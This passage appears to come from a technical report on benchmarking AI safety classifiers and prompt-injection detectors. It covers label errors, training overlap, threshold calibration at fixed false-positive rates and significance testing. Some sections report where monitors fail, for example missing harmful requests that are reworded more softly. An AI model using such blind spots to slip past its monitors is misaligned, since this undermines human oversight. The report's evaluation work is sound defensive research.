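| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 0.690 | 0.862 | 0.172 |

Shieldstral leads Iris slightly on the original sets but trails it by almost 7 points after filtering, dropping from first to sixth among the seven classifiers. The two also switch order on responses.

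Of the 891 requests that Reflection removed, 792 were labeled harmful, so its policy is narrower than those behind the benchmarks. Buyers who share that policy should prefer the ranking from the filtered sets, but those who want a classifier to flag the removed requests would learn more from the one from the original sets.

Another weakness of the filtering is that two of the compared models did it. An item stayed only if DeepSeek's model or GLM's agreed with its label, so the filter removed every item that both judges would have got wrong. That should help both judges, along with any model that makes similar mistakes. The judges don't appear to have benefited more than other models, since Qwen3.8-27B and the two gpt-oss-safeguard models took no part in the filtering and improved by about as much. But those models may share the judges' errors, and a panel with no competing model on it would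 have avoided this uncertainty. Reflection disclosed the judges' role and published the unfiltered results.

Testers can handle policy differences in several other ways. They can give the test's policy to every classifier that accepts one, as Reflection did, although this leaves out classifiers with a fixed policy. They can keep only the items on which all the classifiers' published policies agree, which is fair to every vendor but discards the borderline cases. Or they can test each classifier only on the categories it claims to cover and list the gaps separately.

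A buyer choosing a product should label the test items under their own policy and count every miss, even if this is unfair to vendors whose policies differ. If the buyer wants to block fraud, for example, missed fraud counts against a classifier even if it has no rule against fraud. The report should still separate misses outside the classifier's policy from misses on harm it claims to catch, because changing the policy may easily fix the misses outside it.

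*POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark also called GuardSet-X, is based on more than 1,000 rules extracted from over 150 policy documents in eight fields, such as finance, law and cybersecurity. The researchers used language models with weak safety training to write items that break each rule, then had each item rewritten as a harmless one on the same topic. The set has more than 100,000 items, including single statements, questions, instructions and conversations.

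This design makes gaps in coverage easy to see. On a scale from 0 to 100, Microsoft's Azure Content Safety scored an F1 of 20.2 on messaging and 0 on finance, most likely because financial offenses such as insider trading fall outside the categories it screens for. Llama Guard 4 scored 83.5 on cybersecurity and 5.3 on items based on the EU AI Act. IBM's Granite Guardian 3B scored higher than WildGuard on finance (90.4 to 86.5) but lower on messaging (71.1 to 76.0). All these scores were measured at default settings, so different operating points may explain part of the differences. The method can also produce wrong labels, because when a model writes an item to order, the label is right only if the model followed its instructions.

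### Whether the labels are right

*Safety-Flag* draws 198 to 200 items from each of seven public benchmarks, about half of them harmful, and gives every model the same items. The models still made very different errors. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B wrongly flagged 85% of harmless content on average and missed 8% of harmful content, while the Allen Institute's OLMo-2-7B wrongly flagged 10% of harmless content and missed 54% of harmful content.

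The accompanying audit checked whether the original labels still made sense after conversion to "flag" or "do not flag". GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 relabeled 150 items, 25 from each of six benchmarks, without seeing the existing labels. The audit used Cohen's kappa to measure how closely each model's labels agreed with the existing ones. Kappa is 0 when two sets of labels agree no more often than chance would predict and 1 when they agree completely. It was 0.89 for GPT-5.5 and 0.87 for Claude.

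Labels from Aegis, NVIDIA's safety dataset, agreed least with the two judges, with kappas of 0.68 and 0.61. For 25 evenly split items, that is about four or five disagreements per judge. The judges agreed much better with each other on these items (0.91), which suggests that the labels or the conversion caused the disagreements. But 25 items is a small sample, and two language models can make the same mistake. Having subject experts audit some items would be more convincing, especially for chemistry or biology.

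Wrong labels distort a comparison most when the false-positive limit is strict. Suppose 10 of 1,000 items labeled harmless are actually harmful, and the limit is 1%. A good classifier gives those 10 items high scores, and they account for all 10 false positives it is allowed. The tester then has to set the threshold high enough that the classifier flags no other item labeled harmless, which lowers its detection rate. A worse classifier that misses those 10 items can still flag 10 others within the limit. The wrong labels therefore bias the comparison against the classifier that recognized the harm.

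How accurate the labels must be depends on the false-positive limit. When a second annotator relabeled 200 of the hard harmless prompts in PIDS-Bench, Shire and Kim found one disagreement about whether a prompt was harmless. The true labeling error rate could plausibly be as high as 2.8%. That uncertainty is negligible next to a false-positive rate of 31%, but far too large for a test at 0.1%.

Many test suites now rely on language models for labels. Reflection used three to label the responses in its test. A different panel labeled its training data, and Ovalle and colleagues report that this panel agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 88% of requests and 83% of responses. If the test's labels are about as reliable, they disagree with people on about 17% of responses, which is more than the 5% false-positive limit at which Reflection compares classifiers.

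Testers should correct labels without considering which classifier's score will improve. The developers of HaloGuard, an open safety classifier, reviewed 1,420 of their own model's apparent failures. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) reports that 731 of them (51.5%) were labeling mistakes, 648 were real errors and 41 were debatable. The paper calls the corrected scores a conservative lower bound, since the real and debatable errors still count against the model. But reviewing only failures misses items where the label and the model are wrong in the same way, which still count as successes. The developers also did not review the rival models' failures in this way.

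A fairer procedure is to collect every item where at least one classifier disagrees with the label, add a random sample of items where they all agree with it, and have reviewers relabel the whole batch without seeing the predictions. The random sample gives an estimate of how many wrong labels remain among the items where no classifier disagreed.

An accurate label can also be applied to the wrong text. BeaverTails' annotators judged a chatbot's responses, but some researchers use their labels to test classifiers on the prompts. A response's label may not fit its prompt, because a harmless prompt can get a harmful answer and a harmful prompt can get a refusal. *HoloAegis* (2026) compares the two uses and finds a small average difference, with an AUC of 0.885 on prompts and 0.899 on responses. The gap was wider for illegal acts, where the harm is often in the response, with an AUC of 0.798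 on prompts and 0.834 on responses.

### Items the classifier has already seen

A classifier trained on test items may have memorized the answers. *Baszta* (2026), which presents a Polish safety classifier, compared its training data with six public benchmarks before reporting results. The training data contained 899 of the 900 items in one benchmark, PL-Guard, and 765 of the 900 in a version of it that simulates attacks. Both test sets had been added directly to the training collection, so the paper excluded them from the evaluation.

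*HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) reports that 21.3% of the prompts in the Aegis 2.0 test matched the classifier's training data wholly or in large part. For a Russian set of prompt injections, the figure was 27.1%. The English set is a translation of the same source items, but the check found only 0.07% overlap because it compared wording, which the translation had changed. A low number from a text-matching tool therefore doesn't rule out that a classifier has seen the content in another language or in different words.

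Embeddings can catch some of the overlap that text matching misses. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, so texts with similar meanings get similar lists. *StepGuard* (2026) describes using embeddings to find the training example closest to each test item for a classifier that monitors AI agents. At least 99.7% of the test instructions had no match in the training data with a similarity of 0.90 or more. Descriptions of the agents' tools were more alike across the two sets. Similarity alone can't show whether overlap raised the scores, so the team removed training examples with closely matching tools and retrained the classifier. Its results did not fall systematically.

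| Check | What it can find | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Listing every training source | Whole test sets in the training data | Items copied into another collection |
| Exact text matching | Copied items | Paraphrases and translations |
| Matching shared passages | Partial copies and reused templates | Paraphrases and translations |
| Comparing embeddings | Close paraphrases | Whether the overlap affected the score |
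| Retraining without the matches | The effect of the overlap | Overlap that the earlier checks missed |
| Testing on new items | Signs of memorization in closed models | Whether the new items are simply harder |

When a vendor keeps its training data secret, only the last check works, and the results are hard to interpret. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025), a test of ten classifiers, reports a 57.2% drop in performance on prompts that didn't come from public benchmarks and suggests that training overlap may be responsible. But novel attack prompts may also be harder, and a tester can separate the two explanations only by writing new prompts that match the old ones in topic, length and directness.

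Another warning sign comes from *GuardNet* (2026), where the commercial detector protectai-v2 had a perfect F1 score on a test set that overlaps with public data. On 200 items that none of the compared models had seen, protectai-v2 did worse than GuardNet's own detector, which had an AUC of only 0.747.

A classifier whose training data resembles the test in style has an advantage even after duplicates are removed. Shire and Kim showed this by adding 419 hard harmless prompts to their training data that matched the style of the prompts written for the test but shared no text with them. DeBERTa's false-positive rate on the written test prompts fell from 48.1% to 0.1%. On the public hard prompts it barely moved, from 31.4% to 31.0%, so testing only on the written prompts would have made the problem appear solved.

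The same concern applies to classifiers tested on datasets from the same family as their training data. For this reason, *Safety-Flag* marks WildGuard's results on the WildGuard benchmark and Aegis's results on the Aegis benchmark, and reports them separately. Reflection removed public test items from the unlabeled part of Iris's training data, but that part still drew on the WildGuard and Aegis collections, which also supply tests in Reflection's comparison. A fair suite needs some sources that no vendor has trained on. All variants of a prompt should go into the same set, either calibration or final test, so that a threshold isn't tuned on near-copies of the test items.

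### The mix of harms, languages and formats

The mix of harms in a test can decide which classifier comes first. *FanarGuard* (2025) reports F1 scores for Llama Guard 2 and PolyGuard-Ministral, a classifier unrelated to the POLY-GUARD benchmark. Both average 0.79 over five English benchmarks, but PolyGuard-Ministral leads by 0.78 to 0.66 on WildGuard's test, and Llama Guard 2 leads by 0.91 to 0.72 on a version of XSTest. A tester could put either classifier first by adding more items of the kind it handles better. Each harm's weight should reflect how much the buyer cares about it, and the tester should fix the weights before seeing any results.

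Subject matter can affect a detector's false-positive rate and its miss rate separately. In PIDS-Bench, the word-frequency detector flagged none of the harmless medical texts but 25% of the harmless legal ones. DistilBERT caught at least 99% of attacks phrased in medical, legal or financial language but only 44% of those phrased in the language of computer code. A law firm and a software company could therefore reasonably choose different detectors based on the same test results.

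Format matters at least as much. Shire and Kim took some of the hard harmless prompts and wrapped them in JSON, surrounded them with filler text, or put a line resembling a system instruction in front of them. DeBERTa flagged 81% of the altered prompts, compared with 38% of the hard prompts in their original form. DeBERTa-PI, a commercial detector, flagged all the altered prompts. If the classifier will read documents or tool output, the harmless pool needs to include them.

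For prompted models, results also depend on the wording of the prompt. *Safety-Flag* had models answer "A" to flag an item and "B" to pass it, then swapped the letters in a follow-up. After the swap, Llama-3.1-8B's false-positive rate on XSTest fell from 97% to 33%, while OLMo-2-7B's rate on a set of moral judgments rose from 3% to 73%. Llama's 85% figure therefore partly reflects the prompt. Giving every model the same prompt can favor the models it happens to suit. It is better to use each developer's recommended format, or to try the same number of prompts on each model and choose the best using the calibration set.

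Most of these tests are in English, including XSTest, PIDS-Bench, Safety-Flag and Reflection's suite. The English tests don't measure how many harmless messages in Arabic or Polish a classifier would flag at the same threshold. If a service has users in several languages, the tester should measure the false-positive rate in each language, because the overall rate can be low even when the rate is high in a language that few users write in.

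### Benchmarks that no longer separate classifiers

A benchmark is saturated when the leading models score too close to the maximum to be distinguished. The *XSTest* entry in Stanford AIMS's database of AI tests marks the set as saturated and holds results from 81 models on its 450 prompts. Those results measure whether chat models refuse, so they don't prove that the set is too easy for classifiers. The smaller general-purpose models in Safety-Flag flagged between 9% and 97% of XSTest's safe prompts.

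Better classifiers do seem to be near the ceiling on XSTestHarm, a related set of responses. All seven classifiers in Reflection's comparison had F1 scores between 0.917 and 0.951 on it with the original labels. Ovalle and colleagues also note that many models exceed 95% on several public benchmarks and conclude that these benchmarks are approaching saturation, but nearly all of those scores come from the filtered sets. The filter removed items on which two strong models rejected the label, which was bound to raise the scores of strong models. On the unfiltered request sets, averages range from 0.69 to 0.82, and conflicting policies account for much of the remaining error.

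Once every classifier scores about 98% on a test set, mislabeled items may account for much of the remaining error, and a classifier can rank first by matching the wrong labels. Old test sets are still useful for checking that an update hasn't broken anything. To choose between strong classifiers, testers need new gray-area items that reviewers have labeled carefully.

Deleting the harmful items that every classifier gets right makes an old test set harder and lowers every detection rate, but it keeps the classifiers in the same order. Deleting the harmless items that every classifier gets right is worse, because it raises every false-positive rate, so the tester can no longer match classifiers at a rate that reflects real traffic.

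### A ranking of 14 models by detection rate

A large comparison of open models has several of these problems. In *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026) ran 14 classifiers on 79,331 items and ranked them by detection rate, arguing that missed harm matters more than false alarms. The 4-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3Guard came first, catching 84.0% of harmful items. They report that gpt-oss-safeguard misses 75% of harmful content and call such conservative models dangerous.

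The comparison kept 35,938 harmless items, plenty for measuring false-positive rates, but its main results table omits those rates. Readers can calculate them from the detection rate and precision. Qwen3Guard caught about 36,437 of the 43,393 harmful items with a precision of 0.6879, so it must also have flagged about 16,530 of the harmless ones, or 46%. This report's table gives rates calculated this way for several of the models.

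| Classifier | Detection rate | Implied false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, strict | 84.0% | 46% |
| Nemotron Safety | 77.3% | 31% |
| WildGuard | 73.8% | 33% |
| Granite Guardian | 68.8% | 25% |
| Qwen3Guard, loose | 46.8% | 7% |
| ShieldGemma | 45.5% | 12% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 33.3% | 11% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 24.9% | 7% |

Qwen3Guard ranks first only if its "controversial" label is counted as harmful. Harsh and colleagues acknowledge that it would otherwise rank tenth. Ranking by detection rate alone doesn't penalize a classifier for flagging too much, so a program that flagged everything would beat all 14 models.

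The paper contains one comparison at nearly matched false-positive rates, though it doesn't present it that way. gpt-oss-safeguard and the loose version of Qwen3Guard both flag about 7% of harmless items, but Qwen3Guard catches almost twice as much harm. It also catches more harm than ShieldGemma and Llama Guard 4 while flagging fewer harmless items. The case for Qwen3Guard over those three models on this data is therefore stronger than the published ranking suggests. Whether it ranks above or below Nemotron Safety or WildGuard remains unknown.

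The paper's confusion matrices, which show the shares of correct and incorrect decisions, imply a false-positive rate of about 21% for gpt-oss-safeguard, but its results table implies 7%. The column labeled ROC-AUC equals the average of the detection rate and one minus the false-positive rate. This is the area obtained from a single threshold, so it doesn't show how the classifiers would perform at other thresholds.

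The harmless items also come from a single source, RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of text from the web. An automatic tool scored each text for toxicity, and Harsh and colleagues counted those with a top score of 0.5 or below as harmless. In their results, Qwen3Guard's implied false-positive rate rises from about 25% with a cutoff of 0.3 to about 58% with a cutoff of 0.7, even though the classifier's decisions are the same.

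RealToxicityPrompts also supplies 73% of the harmful items, so the ranking mostly measures how readily a classifier flags offensive web text. The model that "misses 75%" caught 81% of the harmful requests from HarmBench but only 20% of the toxic web text. The researchers also say they evaluated only prompts, although they used BeaverTails, whose labels apply to responses.

The test suite leaves out items about terrorism, weapons and cybercrime because they fall outside its chosen categories. A company that wants to stop people from getting help with a chemical weapon would learn almost nothing about that risk from the remaining 79,331 items.

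## Setting the thresholds and testing the difference

The tester starts with a target false-positive rate and a labeled set of items. They score the items, set and freeze the thresholds, compare detection on new items, and test whether chance could explain the difference. The arithmetic is simple, but most problems come from scores that cluster near 0 and 1, products without an adjustable threshold, and samples too small for the chosen rate.

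### Getting a score from a written verdict

Some classifiers return scores directly. For Iris Content Guard, Ovalle and colleagues use the highest of the 14 category scores.

A classifier that writes "safe" or "unsafe" has a score too, although its text doesn't show it. A language model writes one token at a time, and before each one it assigns a probability to every token it knows. At the point where the verdict begins, the tester reads the probabilities of the verdict words and calculates

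score = P(unsafe) / (P(unsafe) + P(safe))

Suppose the model gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.30, "safe" 0.60 and everything else 0.10. The score is 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.60), or 0.33. The model would write "safe", but a tester who lowered the threshold to 0.3 would flag the item. Ovalle and colleagues add up the probabilities of all the tokens that their software accepts as a form of each verdict. *TWGuard* uses only the probability of the word the model wrote, and subtracts it from 1 if that word was "safe", so the same item would score 0.40. The two formulas give nearly the same score when the verdict words have nearly all the probability, but a tester should still use the same formula for every classifier.

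For the strict reading of Qwen3Guard, Ovalle and colleagues divide the combined probability of "controversial" and "unsafe" by the total for all three labels. For the loose reading, they use only the probability of "unsafe" in the numerator.

A reasoning model needs one more step. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) let the model finish its reasoning, add the opening of the answer field to the text, and read the model's probabilities for "Safe" and "Unsafe" as the next word. When they run the same model without reasoning, they add that opening directly after the prompt.

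Many services return the probabilities of only the most likely tokens, which may not include the less likely verdict. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026), a study of memory in long-running AI agents, requests the top 100 tokens. If neither verdict word appears, it leaves the item out and counts a scoring error instead of assigning a middling score. Ovalle and colleagues are stricter, counting an unusable answer as a miss on a harmful item and a false positive on a harmless one. Leaving items out can make a classifier that fails on difficult inputs look better than it is. A comparison made for a purchase should count failures according to what the deployed system would do. If the system blocks a request whenever the classifier fails, a failure counts as a false positive on a harmless request and a true positive on a harmful one.

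Prompting the model for a confidence score from 0 to 100 is easier but works badly at low false-positive rates. Chegini and colleagues tried both methods on QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, over nine safety test sets. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the average detection rate using word probabilities was 30.6% without reasoning and 16.8% with it. Using confidence scores, it was 10.0% without reasoning and 15.5% with it, and the rate was zero on several sets. The two methods ranked items similarly overall, with an average correlation above 0.8. But models tend to output the same few round numbers, which leaves too few distinct values at the top of the scale to separate the highest 1% of harmless items from the rest.

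### Setting the threshold on harmless items

The calibration set needs only harmless items. The tester scores the set with each classifier and picks the lowest threshold that flags no more than the target share. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) does this for probes at a target of 1%. With 1,000 harmless prompts, the threshold is near the tenth-highest score, and with 5,000 it is near the fiftieth. The thresholds of two classifiers will usually differ, because a score of 0.8 from one doesn't necessarily mean the same thing as 0.8 from the other.

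The threshold depends on which pool of harmless prompts is used to set it. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, set seven monitors to flag 1% of 10,000 prompts from WildChat. The same thresholds flagged 2.0% to 3.6% of a second pool from LMSYS-Chat-1M, another public collection of chatbot conversations. Thresholds set to flag 1% of the second pool flagged only 0.2% to 0.5% of the WildChat prompts.

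The choice of pool also affected how the classifiers compared. Karne counted how many of 344 harmful requests each classifier missed. A chat model had refused all of these requests when they were worded bluntly but answered them when the wording was softer. The table shows the results for the four classifiers that read text.

| Classifier | Missed, 1% of WildChat | Missed, 1% of LMSYS |
|---|---|---|
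| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 162 | 270 |
| WildGuard | 177 | 258 |
| Qwen3Guard | 245 | 330 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 321 | 330 |

Qwen3Guard misses 76 fewer requests than Llama Guard 3 when the thresholds are set on WildChat, but the two miss the same number when the thresholds are set on LMSYS. The ranking of WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard also reverses, although the gap between them is small and gpt-oss-safeguard's verdicts vary from run to run. Both columns show results at a 1% false-positive rate.

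### How many harmless items a threshold needs

A threshold that flags 1% of the calibration set will not flag exactly 1% of future traffic. If the calibration items happen to be easy, the threshold will be too low and the true rate too high, which happens about half the time. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, simulated 1,000 datasets and set a threshold on each so that the observed false-positive rate was at most 5%. Only about half the resulting classifiers had a true rate below 5%. Choosing the threshold by cross-validation, which averages the observed rate over several parts of the data, did no better.

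Their solution is to leave a margin that depends on the sample size. Sort the n harmless scores from lowest to highest and place the threshold just above the kth one, which statisticians call the kth order statistic. The probability that the true false-positive rate exceeds the target α is then at most

v(k) = Σ C(n, j) (1 − α)^j α^(n − j), summed from j = k to n,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j items from n. The tester uses the smallest k for which v(k) is no more than an accepted risk, such as 5%. The formula makes no assumption about the shape of the scores or the quality of the classifier. According to *Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018), the amount of data used to train the classifier doesn't affect the guarantee either, though it does affect how much harm the classifier detects.

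The table applies the formula to a target of 1%. The second column gives the number of calibration items a tester would flag by taking 1% of them, and the third gives the range that would contain the true rate 95% of the time. The last column gives the number a tester could flag under Tong and colleagues' rule at 95% confidence.

| Harmless calibration items | Flags at exactly 1% | Range of the true rate | Flags under the rule |
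|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5 | 0.3% to 2.0% | 1 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.5% to 1.7% | 4 |
| 5,000 | 50 | 0.7% to 1.3% | 38 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.8% to 1.2% | 83 |

With 1,000 items, the tester must set a threshold that flags 0.4% of them to be confident that the false-positive rate is below 1%. The margin shrinks as the sample grows.

Below a certain size, no threshold within the range of the calibration scores gives the guarantee. The strictest one available sits just above the highest harmless score, and for it the formula reduces to (1 − α)^n. The tester therefore needs

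n ≥ log(0.05) / log(1 − α)

A 1% target requires at least 299 harmless items. If a threshold's true false-positive rate were above 1%, the chance that all 299 would pass would be less than 0.99^299, or just under 5%. The same calculation gives minimums of 59 items for a 5% target, 998 for the 0.3% that the service with 20 reviewers could handle, 2,995 for 0.1%, and 5,990 for the 0.05% at which Anthropic's system flagged production queries. With only the minimum number of items, a single unusual harmless item determines the threshold.

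The guarantee reduces detection somewhat, and it covers one classifier at a time. A tester who wants 95% confidence that two classifiers are both below 1% can allow a risk of 2.5% for each, which raises the minimum calibration set from 299 examples to 368. Even then, one might have a true rate of 0.3% and the other 0.9%. The rule suits a buyer who needs to be sure that a deployed classifier won't exceed a limit. For ranking classifiers, setting each threshold at the target rate on a large calibration set will usually bring their rates closer together.

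### Freezing the threshold and reporting the realized rate

The tester then runs the classifiers on items that were not used to set the thresholds and counts how many harmless ones each classifier flags. A result such as "target 1%, realized 1.3%" shows how close a classifier's false-positive rate is to the target.

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) tests three configurations of Llama Guard 4 and Qwen3Guard on prompt injections at a target false-positive rate of 10%. With thresholds chosen on the evaluation items, the configurations caught 49%, 52% and 24% of the injections. With thresholds chosen on 500 random calibration splits, the realized false-positive rate was 11%, and detection was 52%, 54% and 25%. The small rise in detection is consistent with slightly looser thresholds. It does not distort the comparison here because detection rose for all three configurations.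 If one classifier had a realized rate of 1.3% and its rival 0.8%, part of any lead the first had could come from the mismatch.

A single split of the harmless items may favor one classifier by luck, so it helps to repeat the split. Shire and Kim pool their calibration and test prompts, split them again 1,000 times, reset the threshold each time and average the results.

Ovalle and colleagues chose their thresholds on the same items they used to measure detection. This makes the observed false-positive rates match closely, but it fits the thresholds to the test items. To check the effect, they repeated the comparison with five-fold cross-validation, setting the thresholds on four fifths of the items and measuring the results on the remaining fifth, with each fifth held out in turn. Over 20 random divisions, no model's detection rate at the 5% limit changed by more than 1.2 percentage points,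 and Iris stayed first every time. Reusing the items therefore made little difference in that test, though it would be much riskier at a 0.1% limit.

The realized rate is an estimate. If a classifier flags 10 of 1,000 harmless test items, the 95% interval for its true rate runs from about 0.5% to 1.8%. If it flags none of n independent items, the rule of three puts the true rate below about 3/n at 95% confidence, which is 0.3% for 1,000 items. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3, so the rule approximates the minimum sample size calculation above. If a vendor reports no false alarms on 200 harmless prompts, the upper limit is about 1.5%, or 15,000 false alarms per million harmless requests.

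### Tied and saturated scores

When many items share a score, a threshold flags either all of them or none. Suppose the target false-positive rate is 1%, which allows 10 flags among 1,000 harmless items. Four of the items score 1.00 and the next 30 all score 0.99. Including the 30 would flag 34 items, so the threshold has to be above 0.99, and the actual rate is 0.4%. A classifier with finer scores can reach the full 1%, which gives it an advantage. The tester can remove the advantage by comparing both classifiers at 0.4%, or by flagging a random fifth of the items that score 0.99.

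If 12 harmless items tie for the highest score, no ordinary threshold meets the limit. Shire and Kim's definition then sets the threshold to infinity, so the classifier flags nothing and its detection rate is zero. This can happen even if the classifier ranks most items well.

Reasoning models come close to this situation because they tend to assign nearly all the probability to their final verdict, right or wrong. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) examined a 3-billion-parameter reasoning guard that screens text and images, and found that 99.8% of its scores were at 0 or 1. Limiting the guard's false-positive rate to 1% cut its detection rate to about a tenth of its value at the default setting. A guard that caught 80% of harmful items by default would then catch about 8%.

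Na tested only one reasoning guard and built a competing classifier, ResponseGuard, which gives a score without writing any reasoning. The finding describes the reasoning guard's loss, so it doesn't show how far ahead ResponseGuard would be at the same false-positive rate. But Chegini and colleagues at Apple found the same pattern in several other models. The clearest case is a version of Llama-3-8B they trained to classify harmful content. The table gives its average results over nine test sets when it reasons first.

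| Setting | Harmless flagged | Harmful caught |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 15.3% | 76.9% |
| 5% limit | at most 5% | 46.0% |
| 3% limit | at most 3% | 32.2% |
| 1% limit | at most 1% | 13.8% |

Without reasoning, the same model caught 40.0% at the 1% limit, although its overall accuracy was lower. To find out why, Chegini and colleagues interrupted the reasoning after each token and read the verdict probabilities. The model gave one harmless input a 9% probability of being unsafe at the start and 99% by the end. A stricter threshold can't separate harmless items that score this high from correct detections.

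Saturation is most harmful when a model's default false-positive rate is well above the target. On one dataset for a related task, detecting unsupported answers to questions about COVID-19, QwQ-32B's default false-positive rate with reasoning was only 2.4%. At the 1% limit, it detected 70.6% of unsupported answers with reasoning and 26.6% without. Testers therefore can't assume that reasoning always lowers detection at strict false-positive rates, and should measure both modes if the model offers them.

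Rounding makes saturation worse. In Karne's test, the 1% threshold for gpt-oss-safeguard-120b lay within 0.00000001 of 1. Standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds a number that close to 1 to exactly 1. The tester can avoid this loss by using log-odds, the logarithm of P(unsafe) minus the logarithm of P(safe). This keeps the items in the same order but spreads out the ends of the scale, so a probability of 0.99999999 becomes about 18.4.

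Log-odds can't restore distinctions that the model never made. *Memory Is a Derivation* reports that between 84% and 99% of scores from Google's Gemma model sat at the limit of what the software could read. Replacing those values with exact probabilities changed none of 120 decisions, which suggests the near-binary scores came from the model. Log-odds also can't remove noise. Between 17% and 25% of requests changed verdict between runs of gpt-oss-safeguard, so Karne ran it three times at the frozen threshold and took a majority vote. Karne also tried looser targets of 5% and 10%, but ties held the realized rates to 4.0% and 7.2%. Listing those results under "5%" and "10%" without the realized rates would understate what the model could do at the full target rates.

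Several remedies produce finer scores:

- **Average the scores with and without reasoning.** On the COVID-19 set, this raised QwQ-32B's detection at 1% to 79.2%, above either mode alone. It requires running the model twice.
- **Ask for more certainty.** Chegini and colleagues told QwQ-32B to answer "unsafe" only if it was at least 90% certain. On ToxicChat, its detection at 1% with reasoning rose from 21.5% to 40.1%.
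- **Average several runs.** This helps only if the verdict varies. When Na had the reasoning guard redo its reasoning, only 2.5% of its verdicts on text changed, so repeated runs would add few intermediate scores.

Each remedy creates a different classifier with its own cost and speed. A tester who tries several should choose among them before the final test, using harmful and harmless items that are not in that test, and should allow the same choice among variants for the rival classifiers.

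### Products with only a few settings

Some products return only a yes or no, or offer a few named levels. If the other classifier has an adjustable threshold, the tester can set it to match the fixed product's false-positive rate. Suppose the fixed product flags 24 of 2,000 harmless calibration items. The tester sets the adjustable classifier to flag 24 of the same 2,000, then compares the two on the test set. For a filter with three levels, the tester reports three comparisons, one per level. Goehausen and Sousa used a version of this method, matching their detector to rivals' published rates. Running both products on the same harmless items is better, because a published rate may have been measured on easier ones.

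If neither product is adjustable, random choice between two settings can fill the gap. Take a product whose stricter setting has false-positive rate f₁ and detection rate d₁, and whose looser setting has f₂ and d₂. To reach a rate f between them, the tester applies the looser setting to each item with probability

q = (f − f₁) / (f₂ − f₁)

and the stricter setting otherwise. The expected detection rate is d₁ + q(d₂ − d₁). The tester can calculate this without actually drawing random numbers.

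On Reflection's requests, Qwen3Guard's loose reading flags 5.9% of harmless items and catches about 50% of harmful ones, while its strict reading flags 29.3% and catches about 86%. Applying the strict reading to a random 18% or so of items, and the loose reading to the rest, gives a false-positive rate of 10% and a detection rate of about 57%. Thresholds on the model's scores do better at the same 10% limit, catching 61.9% with the loose score and 57.9% with the strict one. Choosing randomly between the readings therefore gives a fair but somewhat low estimate of the detection rate for a product that hides its scores.

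This method works for comparing products but is a poor way to run one. An attacker whose request was blocked at one setting could resend it and might get the other setting, which blocks fewer requests.

Choosing randomly between settings also becomes meaningless when the settings are far apart. At its default, Classifier A in the first worked example catches 90% of harmful items and flags 10% of harmless ones. If A had no other setting, the tester could reach a 1% false-positive rate by applying it to a random tenth of the items and passing the rest, but it would then catch only 9% of harmful items. The same classifier caught 70% with an adjustable threshold, so the 9% figure reflects the lack of an adjustable threshold more than the classifier's quality.

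In such cases the products have no useful match. The tester can publish both operating points and leave the products unranked, unless one catches more harm and also flags fewer harmless items. *Memory Is a Derivation* reports models with nearly binary scores at their default decision and tunes a threshold only for the one model with graded scores.

Interpolation causes serious errors when the tester interpolates over the wrong quantity. The mixing formula uses the probability of applying each setting, but the public code that *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* re-examined in November 2026 used the numerical value of the threshold. In the worst case, the code reported a false-positive rate of 50% where counting gave 1.5%. The classifier had a single cutoff on one measure of text overlap, so it produced only two scores. Any threshold between them flags the same items, and a threshold at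 or below the low score flags everything. The code drew a straight line from 1.5% at the high score to 100% at the low score and read off the value at 0.5, roughly halfway along.

The classifier could have a false-positive rate of 50% only if someone randomly chose to flag everything about half the time. The error shrinks when scores are finer. For a classifier that combines three measures, the code gave 2.16% and direct counting gave 1.93%. Each of the 21 classifiers had either a wrong false-positive rate or a wrong detection rate, but their AUCs were unaffected because AUC depends only on the order of the scores.

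A reader can sometimes spot this mistake without the data, because a false-positive rate measured on 1,500 items must correspond to a whole number of flags. The code's exact figure was 0.500036, which would mean 750.05 flags.

### Testing the difference in detection

The tester should run both classifiers on the same harmful items, because the items they classify differently show which is better. Suppose classifiers A and B each have a realized false-positive rate close to 1%, and both are run on 1,000 harmful items.

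| | B catches | B misses |
|---|---|---|
| A catches | 640 | 60 |
| A misses | 40 | 260 |

A catches 70% of the items and B catches 68%. The 900 items on which they agree don't help determine which is better. Of the 100 on which they disagree, 60 favor A. If the two were equally good, each disagreement would be as likely to favor A as B, and the chance of 60 or more favoring A would be about 2.8%. The exact McNemar test also counts splits at least this uneven in B's favor, which would be just as likely, so it doubles the figure to get a two-sided p-value of about 0.057.

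A p-value of 0.057 means that equally good classifiers would produce a split at least this uneven about 6% of the time. It doesn't mean that A has a 94% chance of being better. The usual cutoff of 0.05 is also arbitrary, since moving a single item to make the split 61 to 39 would lower the p-value to 0.035. The size of the gap is more useful to a buyer. Its 95% interval runs from about 0 to 4 percentage points, so A might be clearly better or no better at all.

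Ignoring the pairing discards most of this information. A test that treated 700 of 1,000 and 680 of 1,000 as results from separate groups would give a p-value of about 0.33. Even with pairing, detecting small differences requires many items. If A and B really disagreed on 10% of harmful items, in a ratio of 6 to 4, a tester would need about 2,000 harmful items for an 80% chance of a p-value below 0.05.

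Results for single categories are based on far fewer items. Iris's detection rate on Reflection's 157 chemical-weapons requests has a 95% interval from about 53% to 68%, which includes the best competitors' rate. Testing many categories separately also produces false discoveries. If two equally good classifiers were compared in 14 independent categories, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 could reach about one half. The tester should name the categories that matter before seeing any results.

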